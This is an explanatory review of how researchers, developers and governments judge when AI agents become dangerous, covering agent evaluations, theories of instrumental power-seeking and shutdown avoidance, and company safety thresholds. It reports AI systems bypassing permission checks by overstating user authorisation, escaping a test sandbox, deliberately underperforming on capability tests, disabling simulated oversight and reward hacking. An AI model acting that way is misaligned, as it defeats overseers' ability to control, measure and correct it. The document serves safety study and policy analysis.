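# At what level of capability AI systems begin dangerous autonomous, open-ended goal pursuit

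## The question and how it is tested

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line and takes many steps by itself towards a goal. Companies now give agents jobs that last hours or days, with loose instructions and little supervision. Researchers, developers and governments are trying to work out at what level of ability such systems become dangerous, meaning that they might copy themselves, gather money or computing power, improve themselves or break into other people's networks without being asked.

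Most of this work aims to prevent loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed research review published in February, defines loss of control as situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines it similarly, as having "no clear path to regaining control", and includes cases in which people passively cede control to machines. Tests of agents mostly concern active loss of control, in which a system's own actions undermine the people who should be able to stop it.

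### From one task to open-ended work

Suppose a programmer asks a model why a database query runs slowly. The model produces a few paragraphs, and the programmer tries one suggestion and ignores another. The programmer, not the model, makes any changes to the database.

Now the programmer gives the same model the code, a terminal and a test server, asks for a faster checkout page by Monday, and goes home. The model has to work out whether the query is the problem. It reads files, changes some of them, runs tests, hits an error and tries again, perhaps several hundred times. During the night, a command fails because the model's account lacks permission. It has no instructions for this case, so it could stop and leave a note, or it could use an administrator's password that it found in a configuration file an hour earlier. This is open-ended goal pursuit on a small scale, because the model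 chooses its own steps and has no list of permitted means.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's tests of the models, reports rare cases of something close to the permission problem. In these cases, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. They made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, and they served the user's task rather than any independent goal. A long job can involve many completions, so the rate per job could be higher.

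The model's parameters are the same in both halves of the database example, but the scaffold differs. The scaffold is the software that feeds the model information, runs its commands and returns the results. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that this difference is large enough to make a model's answers about itself poor evidence of what an agent running on it will do. A questionnaire gives the model a short description, in which someone has already picked out the relevant facts, and a couple of permitted answers. An agent gets chat messages, half-relevant emails and directory listings, has to infer which of them matter, and can do whatever its tools allow. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their case is preliminary and that the question remains empirical.

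### Capability, propensity and opportunity

People who call an AI system dangerous may mean that it is able to do harm, that it is inclined to, or that it has the access to do so. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young roughly define a model's capabilities as the things it would usually succeed at if it tried. Propensity is how the model tends to behave; it may know how to help someone build a weapon and still refuse. Opportunity depends on the people who deploy the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* breaks opportunity down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the agent can reach (such as the internet or cloud computing), and what its operators have authorised it to do, such as running code or spending money. The report's loss-of-control scenarios require all three factors.

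If testers tell an agent in an isolated environment to copy itself to another machine and it succeeds, they learn something about its capability but nothing about whether it would do this unasked. To test that, other testers might borrow a scenario from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young and give the same agent ordinary office work, with an email in the inbox announcing that a newer model will replace it tomorrow. If the agent never copies itself in a thousand runs, that is some evidence of a harmless propensity, but only if it could have made the copy and had registered what the email implied. An incompetent agent would produce the same result. Neither test measures a company's exposure, which also depends on what its agent can access. A chatbot that answers customers' questions about parcels has no means of starting a new server, while an agent that manages cloud accounts may start servers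 every day.

Danger and disobedience are also distinct. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno points out that one model can obediently help a malicious user do harm, while another may break a rule only because it is trying to help.

The three properties also affect one another, which complicates testing. Enough capability can create opportunity. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had found a way out of their isolated environment and gained internet access that nobody had given them. Propensity can also distort measurements of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions.

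### The parts of an agent test

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described a capability test in an example protocol in 2024. Testers take a particular version of a model, put it in a scaffold with tools, and give it tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where misbehaviour should do no damage. METR's tasks ranged from questions that take a person a minute or two to projects that take 64 to 256 hours. They were divided into seven levels, with the tasks in each about four times as long as those in the level below. METR wanted to know whether a system could carry out a substantial harmful job from start to finish without humans being the bottleneck, regardless of whose idea the harm was, so a job ordered by someone who had stolen the model would count.

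To score an agent, the testers average its success rate within each level and add up the averages. If S is the sum, the score in hours is

H = 4^S / 60.

An agent that completed every task in the lowest three levels but none of the longer tasks would have S = 3 and a score of 64 minutes. METR used a continuous score instead of a single pass mark so that developers could see how close a model was to a threshold and how fast it was approaching it.

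A single score still leaves out a good deal. METR illustrates the formula with invented agents. One is nearly perfect on tasks under an hour, finishes 70% of day-long tasks and never finishes a week-long one, which gives it a score of 8.2 hours. Another fails 30% of the time on tasks of several minutes, but its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, and it completes a fifth of the month-long tasks. It scores only 2.8 hours. Someone worried about rare, ambitious actions by a system that runs in thousands of copies might well fear the second agent more, even though an employer would want the first.

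Results also vary from run to run, even with the same agent and the same prompt. METR therefore advises testers to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless they have repeated the tasks enough times for the whole 95% confidence interval to fall below it. People then read the transcripts of failed runs to check whether a bug or an ambiguous instruction was to blame. They should also read the transcripts of successful runs, because models have become better at reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task as intended.

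Outsiders tend to overlook elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. A low score can come from a weak model, but also from a poor prompt, a missing tool or too little computing time. METR's protocol sets the computing budget at no less than twice the cost of human labour on the task. Testers improve the prompts, the scaffold and the model's training on a separate set of development tasks, to avoid tuning the agent to the test tasks. They have done enough when another team could not quickly and predictably do better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes similar work in the company's biology tests. Staff used a version of the model without harmlessness safeguards so that refusals would not lower the scores, gave it specialised tools, rewrote prompts after studying failures, and reported the highest score from any snapshot of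 the model.

Pushing a model hard toward a behavior would undermine a propensity test, which measures what the model tends to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions models that disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs". This shows that the models could disable it, but is weaker evidence of whether they would do so in ordinary use.

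*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* ties findings from these tests to a particular combination of model, scaffold, environment, task and budget. So a statement like "the model cannot replicate" leaves out most of what a reader needs to know.

### The inability argument

The simplest reason to regard a model as safe is that it cannot do much, which safety researchers call the inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes such a system as "not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to". The argument is attractive because, if it holds, nobody needs to know anything about the model's propensities or trust whoever deploys it.

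*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. A red team, people acting as the adversary, lists the ways the system could cause a catastrophe. Trying these out would be dangerous, so the red team picks proxy tasks, which are safe tasks the system would need to be able to do to carry out the plan. In one example, an AI system supports itself on the internet and replicates until it has accumulated significant money. The proxy task is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. If the system cannot do this after further training on human demonstrations, it probably could not carry out the rest of the plan.

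The extra training must also bring out whatever ability is there, and the system must not acquire the ability later, by learning during use or through a better scaffold. The red team must be roughly as inventive as the users and AI systems it is trying to anticipate, which Clymer and colleagues admit could be difficult to justify. They propose leaving a margin of safety by showing that the model fails at much easier versions of the dangerous task, so that the conclusion still holds if the model is modestly more capable than the tests suggested.

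Failure at a necessary step rules out the plan, but success at it proves very little, since a model that can open an account may still be unable to amass a fortune. When a model starts passing its proxy tasks, its developer loses a reason for believing that it is safe, though the model has not been shown to be dangerous. Failure at an easier proxy task is more reassuring, but some model will also pass that task sooner. Clymer and colleagues expected the argument to become harder to make as systems grow more capable, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on their list.

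In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Its models already scored too high on most of its autonomy tests for the tests to measure further improvement, and the company relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) judged in its original review that the survey provided little evidence, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because of results from its own tests and because no one had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

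In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty. The model saturated many of the company's most concrete and objectively scored tests, so Anthropic had to rely on performance trends, described as "highly noisy and backward-looking", and on the impressions of its staff. It still judged catastrophic risks to be low, but said this was a matter of judgement. In September it raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intend, from very low to low. It cited greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests, though no test score had crossed a threshold.

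When developers can no longer argue that a system is unable to cause harm, Clymer and colleagues expect them to rely on control arguments, which hold that safeguards would stop it, and later on trustworthiness arguments, which hold that it would not cause harm even though it could. The focus moves from the system's capability to its opportunity to cause harm, and then to its propensity to do so. Clymer and colleagues think trustworthiness arguments for advanced systems will probably require fundamental research advances.

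### No agreed stage

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says experts disagree about what combination or level of abilities loss of control would require. It lists seven candidate abilities, including deception, persuasion, oversight evasion and autonomous replication. Even with agreed thresholds, the danger would be difficult to judge, because abilities may interact in ways that nobody yet understands well. In 2024, METR offered one very conservative bound, judging that a model that scored under an hour on its protocol was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. METR did not feel able to defend any mapping from higher scores to danger.

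The question is hard to answer partly because "dangerous" doesn't specify a harm. Musheno's explainer for CSIS compares each harmful outcome to a gate at a certain height and an actor's resources to a ladder, to which AI adds some of the missing rungs. An agent with only a computer network may already be close to causing one harm but very far from causing another that requires a laboratory. On this view, the level at which AI becomes dangerous depends on the harm in question.

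*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), a review of the available evaluations, found emerging support for strategic deception and reward hacking but called situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, highly contested. Earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had said that leading models were starting to show it reliably. The review attributes its generally weak findings to immature evaluation science and warns against reading them as a sign of low risk. That seems right, but it also means that weak findings support almost no conclusion about the capability level at which the danger begins.

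The available evidence is of very different kinds. Theorists have argued that money, access and staying switched on are instrumental goals, which a capable agent is likely to pursue because they are useful for almost any purpose. Companies and governments have written down the thresholds at which they would act. Testers have measured how well AI systems can replicate themselves, work unsupervised for long periods and attack networks, and have staged situations to see what models choose to do. Since the summer of 2026 there have also been serious incidents to study. Experts have made forecasts too, but they still disagree.

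## Arguments from theory that capable agents will seek power

Long before there were any AI agents to test, researchers predicted that such agents would resist being switched off. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that an AI system with a harmless goal may not be harmless, and expected sufficiently advanced systems to protect themselves, acquire resources and, with some exceptions, resist changes to their goals.

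### The argument from useful means

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) develops the idea with two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some things help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, protection of the agent's goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

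A system whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi has a reason to stay on and keep that goal, because it would stop calculating digits if someone switched it off or gave it a new goal. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, which would let it calculate more digits. Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent has a reason to use. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to keep checking that there really are 32, as long as it has no better use for those resources and using them has no downside.

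As a numbered argument, the case runs roughly like this:

1. A highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal.
2. For most final goals, in most situations, an agent is more likely to succeed if it stays operational, keeps its goals and has more resources.
3. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise this and act on it.
4. So many highly intelligent agents will try to stay operational, protect their goals and gain resources, unless something in their design prevents it.
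5. People own resources that such an agent could use, and they can switch it off or change its goals.
6. So many such agents will have a reason to act against people's interests.

The argument doesn't require the agent to have anything like a survival instinct. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" for this reason. He points out that people have no drive to file tax returns, even though filing them helps with many goals by keeping people out of trouble.

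Premise 1 concerns what is possible in principle, and Bostrom doesn't claim that developers could easily give a system any goal they liked. Premise 2 has exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. It might also find that extra resources are not worth the effort, because it lacks the technology to get them easily or because equally powerful rivals are in the way. Premise 3 brings in the agent's ability, but only as a matter of degree, and Bostrom mostly discusses agents that reason far better than any human.

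### A theorem about staying switched on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this argument mathematically. It uses a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. An agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions, and each state has a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy outperforms. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones.

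They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s,

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

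A small case shows why shutdown does badly. Suppose an agent has two buttons. One shuts it down for good. The other opens a corridor with n doors, each leading to a state where the agent can stay forever. Draw a reward for each of the n + 1 end states independently from one continuous distribution, and suppose the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. The best policy is then to go wherever the reward is highest. Before the draw, nothing distinguishes one end state from another, so each has the same chance, 1/(n + 1), of being the best. The best policy therefore avoids shutdown with probability

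n / (n + 1).

With three doors, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is 3/4, and with 99 doors it is 99%. The agent needs no aversion to shutdown for this to happen, because shutdown is only one of many options that are equally likely to be best for its goal.

The definition of power agrees. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. In a corridor with three doors, a very patient agent has a power of about 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. (The match with the probability above is a coincidence of the even spread.)

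Turner and colleagues' result doesn't require the rewards to be independent. Any four different rewards can be assigned to shutdown and the three doors in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and the corridor is the better choice in the other 18. Their general result covers choices between two separate sets of long-run outcomes, where one set contains a relabelled copy of the other. For any initial assignment of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

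The result isn't true by definition. Turner and colleagues also built an environment where the action leading to more power is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

The small case assumes that the agent has an optimal policy, meaning the best one there is, and that it sees all of its surroundings. A trained AI system has whatever policy its training produced, and it usually sees only part of its surroundings. If it never works out what the second button does, the theorem doesn't predict that it will press that button. Turner and colleagues say that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

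"Drawn independently" means that we know nothing about what the agent wants, but developers know something because they choose the training tasks and rewards. A model that has seen thousands of examples of stopping when told to may not treat shutdown as just one outcome among many. Training could also make power-seeking more likely if it rewards agents for getting past obstacles and gathering the resources a long task needs. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but suspect that rewards which don't encourage bad power-seeking may be hard to find.

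### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the usual arguments run together three claims of very different strength:

- Power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
- A wide range of agents will pursue power.
- A wide range of agents will pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

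Showing that power is useful doesn't establish the claim about disempowerment, which a forecast of catastrophe needs. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without wiping out its competitors, since it may also give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

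Thorstad argues that the theorem doesn't close this gap because it concerns whether agents avoid shutdown. Avoiding shutdown matters a great deal if an agent is already trying to disempower people, but it doesn't show that the agent would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies tend to disempower others.

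Thorstad then objects to counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. In the small case above, suppose the agent can settle in m states in Dreamland or n states behind the doors. The best policy enters Dreamland with probability m/(m + n), which is 97% for 97 Dreamland states and three doors. By this reasoning, developers could perhaps make agents safe by adding harmless states. That may sound absurd because a sensible agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much the same. But if an agent can group states like this, we can't infer much about shutdown from the number of states either.

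Defenders of the theorem could answer that money and computing power lead to outcomes that really differ, whereas 97 ways of counting sheep do not. That seems right, but it assumes something about which differences an agent cares about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption.

Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's values helps predict its behaviour. Suppose someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added as options, most rearrangements of the person's values favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, an agent with a reasonable capacity to learn values, trained in a reasonable environment, may be unlikely to end up with most of the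 values that Turner and colleagues count.

This objection depends on training going fairly well. Thorstad accepts that trained systems will be misaligned to some degree, but he argues that some misalignment is harmless, as with an agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. Known cases of systems learning the wrong goal, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys instead of opening chests, mostly involve very simple systems. Thorstad expects language models to do better because they understand moral reasons. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

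This is weak evidence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's objection to questionnaires applies here, because the model was answering a question about an imaginary case, with no tools and nothing to gain. Knowing why an action is wrong is also a capability, and under the orthogonality thesis an agent can have that knowledge without caring that the action is wrong. Thorstad's broader point still holds, though. Someone who predicts catastrophe has to say how far a system's goals will depart from what people want, and the theorem doesn't show this.

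### Agents with random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow concedes more to Bostrom than Thorstad does. Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent, called Sia, has desires picked at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably do if she were perfectly rational. In a one-off choice between two acts, he finds that she is equally likely to prefer either. Power is a hindrance to some desires. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing advanced technology first would slow her down.

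When there are more options, or one choice leads to another, Gallow does find three biases. Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. In many decisions she leans towards keeping her current desires, as Bostrom predicted. She also leans towards acts that give her more choices later. In Gallow's example of this third bias, Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With four prizes, the game has the same structure as the corridor with three doors, and she waits on the first day with probability 3/4 if she cares only about which prize she gets and her desire for each comes from the same distribution.

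Gallow denies that wanting more choices amounts to wanting to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play, because playing may lead to further choices. Other agents also tend to create more decisions for Sia to make, so wiping out humans might leave her with fewer.

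Gallow adds that an agent can be more likely to choose one option than another and still be unlikely to choose it. People asked for a number between one and a billion pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they still hardly ever pick it. However, he also proves that when Sia has n options that each lead to different possible futures, she chooses any given one with probability at least 1/2^(n−1). With three options, that is at least 25%, so if one of them would disempower humanity, giving Sia random desires would be dangerous whether or not those desires favoured power.

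Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also argues that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be enough to worry about. Replying to Gallow and to earlier work by Thorstad, he defends only part of the claim that power is useful for most goals. He treats power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the agent's control in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

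Gallow had already objected that some definitions make the value of power trivial, just as free birthday candles are trivially worth having. Tarsney answers that his results also show when an agent would give something up for power. An agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that extends its control in every direction.

The two models differ over what an agent can care about. Gallow lets Sia have desires about the act itself, so she may prefer not to interrupt her calculations even if the interruption would bring her more computers. In Tarsney's main model, an agent cares only about final outcomes, so extra options can never make its position worse. Tarsney also considers agents that dislike power-seeking in itself. He argues that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it, so agents might still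 lean towards power on balance. We know more about the goals of trained systems, and developers could try to instil the aversion.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose, which limits his own position. An example with four possible outcomes illustrates his proof. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster should rule out the disaster, since it then gets an acceptable outcome for certain instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that wants only one particular outcome should raise its probability, since that gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. So nobody can say which option gives more power without knowing something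 about the agent's goals.

Other philosophers question the logic of instrumental convergence itself. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it still has. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin, 2024) argues that the case for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support the conclusion that capable agents would be dangerous. Even if both objections succeed, a system could still behave dangerously, because training may give it a habit of protecting its goals or gathering resources even if rationality doesn't require it to.

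### Where a level of ability could come in

These models all assume ideally rational agents, so little follows from them about an agent that is merely competent. Turner and colleagues consider limited agents in an appendix. In their example, an agent can go left or right. Two end states are easy to reach on the left. On the right, one is easy to reach, and two more can be reached only through two particular actions among more than anyone could ever try. An optimal agent has more power on the right, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those two actions, so in practice it has more power on the left.

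If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent acting at random in this environment has a power of 1/2. One that knows how to reach the three easy end states has 3/4, and one that can reach all five has 5/6. An agent therefore gains power by learning more. A weak agent and a strong one may also seek power by going in opposite directions. If a weaker model ignores some route to power, we can infer little from that about what a stronger one will do.

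Tarsney argues that ability also matters because the problem of ranking options by power mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. Someone who can bring about almost any outcome can satisfy almost any goal. Such an agent would usually be tempted to seek that power, unless its prospects were already very good or it would have to give up too much in the attempt. Instrumental convergence may predict rather little in a world of many competing powers, where seeking more power is risky and rules out a quiet life. On this account, an agent's behaviour could change as near-absolute power came within reach, even if its goals stayed the same.

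The closest thing in theory to a dangerous stage comes from Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, who sets three conditions:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, political strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
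- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what it would gain by having power over people and its surroundings.

A system has to meet all three. A program that predicts protein shapes better than any biologist but makes no plans isn't the kind of agent Carlsmith has in mind. An AI office assistant might plan its work well and still not qualify, because it has no useful grasp of what controlling its own servers would allow.

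A system that meets all three conditions is not dangerous by definition. Carlsmith's argument, as Thorstad summarizes it, has six premises. The first is that building such systems will become possible and affordable by 2070. The others are that people will have strong incentives to build them; that aligned versions will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive; that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways; that this will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity; and that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

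The conditions are also hard to turn into a threshold. Carlsmith doesn't say how accurate "reasonable accuracy" has to be, and nobody can convert his conditions into a score in hours on METR's protocol. Turner and colleagues explicitly make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible, and Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what future systems will want. Theory gives a reason to expect capable agents to keep their options open and gather resources, and to do so more as they understand more and can do more. Finding the level of ability at which this tendency appears in a trained model requires experiments on what models choose to do.

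## Where companies and governments draw the line

Theory doesn't establish a level of ability at which an AI system becomes dangerous, so developers have set their own thresholds. The best-known are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Each lists abilities that would require the company to assess a model further or protect it better. Many of these abilities involve people using AI to build weapons or attack networks. The thresholds below concern what AI systems might do by themselves, or how much they could speed up AI research and development (R&D).

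| Threshold | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on AI systems with wide access and some capacity for autonomy and subterfuge, so that sabotage could plausibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe for good | Regular public reports on the systems' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk |
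| Anthropic: automated R&D | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments and outside review |
| Google: stealth and situational awareness | The model understands its setting and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | Periodic risk assessments, with extra safeguards if Google finds the risk unacceptable |
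| Google: R&D acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | A safety case before release or risky internal use, and stronger security |
| Google: R&D automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | A safety case, and stronger security still |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024 | Stronger security |
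| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months running | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

### What the thresholds measure

Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends on opportunity as well as capability. A model could exceed the threshold when writing training code at Anthropic but fall well below it when answering customers' questions about parcels. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside major AI companies, where a system might influence how its successors are trained and what evidence people use to judge their safety. At first, a developer could rely largely on the argument that its models are unable to carry out sabotage. As models improve, it would also need evidence about monitoring and the models' propensities.

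A model reaches Google's stealth threshold if tests leave real doubt about whether it could significantly undermine human control, so the burden of proof is on the company. Google can still release the model after judging that it very probably lacks the propensity to cause significant harm. That decision may depend on experiments about what the model tends to do, which are harder to interpret than capability tests.

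The research thresholds require very different amounts of acceleration. Anthropic explains its doubling with an example. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one, which gives

9 × 9 = 81.

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a fivefold speed-up. On the same scale, that would be a gain of 9^5, or about 59,000, if it lasted a whole year. However, OpenAI measures the speed-up in generations of models, so a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 would have to take about four weeks. Google doesn't put a number on "substantially".

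Anthropic revised its threshold in July 2026 to settle how to treat AI tools that only offset a slowdown in research. If research was getting harder and would have slowed to half its usual pace, but AI tools kept it at the usual pace, progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without them. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because progress might just continue at that pace. The company wants to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster, and admits that this has been hard to pin down. The same model could therefore be above or below the threshold depending on how difficult AI research is that year.

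Companies that measure progress may also notice the danger late. OpenAI calls its threshold of a fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator, and Google's acceleration threshold applies only once a model has already sped up research. Anthropic tries to avoid the problem by also counting a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed.

### Who decides, and what has to stop

OpenAI first runs automated tests, with scores chosen in advance to indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with other evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. A board committee oversees their decisions. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its main ones to give itself time to prepare. For AI research, it also looks at how much its own work has sped up, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly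 more effort into this research than it does.

Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final judgement on each risk report. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

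The companies also differ over when they would stop. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this commitment with plans for the company and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it made the change because if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

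Anthropic still commits to delaying development as needed in some circumstances. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated R&D threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Another is when all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. It also says it may pause whenever it thinks it should. But its policy doesn't oblige it to stop in a close race with less careful rivals, which is the main case it worries about.

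Google requires adequate security for a model's weights, or parameters, before it develops the model further. Its other safeguards for these thresholds need to be adequate only before external release and high-risk internal use. OpenAI is the only one of the three with a plain rule to halt development. However, it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, provided it announces the change and remains more protective than the rival.

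OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has the same rule. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. After models escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported a dispute over whether the models had reached the threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this incident didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another person interviewed thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of flaw.

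In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a new model, Astra. Its framework called for a halt until it had specified suitable safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the company had not specified them when it wrote the rule. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Some Astra training continued under stricter security. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and described safeguards for releasing it.

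So the threshold did have an effect, and it was expensive. But OpenAI wrote the rule, decided when it applied and worked out what would satisfy it while Astra was already in development. It also said in August that it would revise the framework because upcoming models required a broader approach.

### How self-replication lost its place

An AI system's ability to copy itself was once the most prominent sign that it might be getting out of human control. Anthropic's 2023 policy automatically required stronger safeguards for models capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, which roughly means acquiring resources, making copies of themselves and adapting to obstacles. In October 2024, the company reduced this trigger to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger partly to have some threshold while it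 learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought replication at the levels it first considered justified the stronger safeguards. The current policy has no replication threshold.

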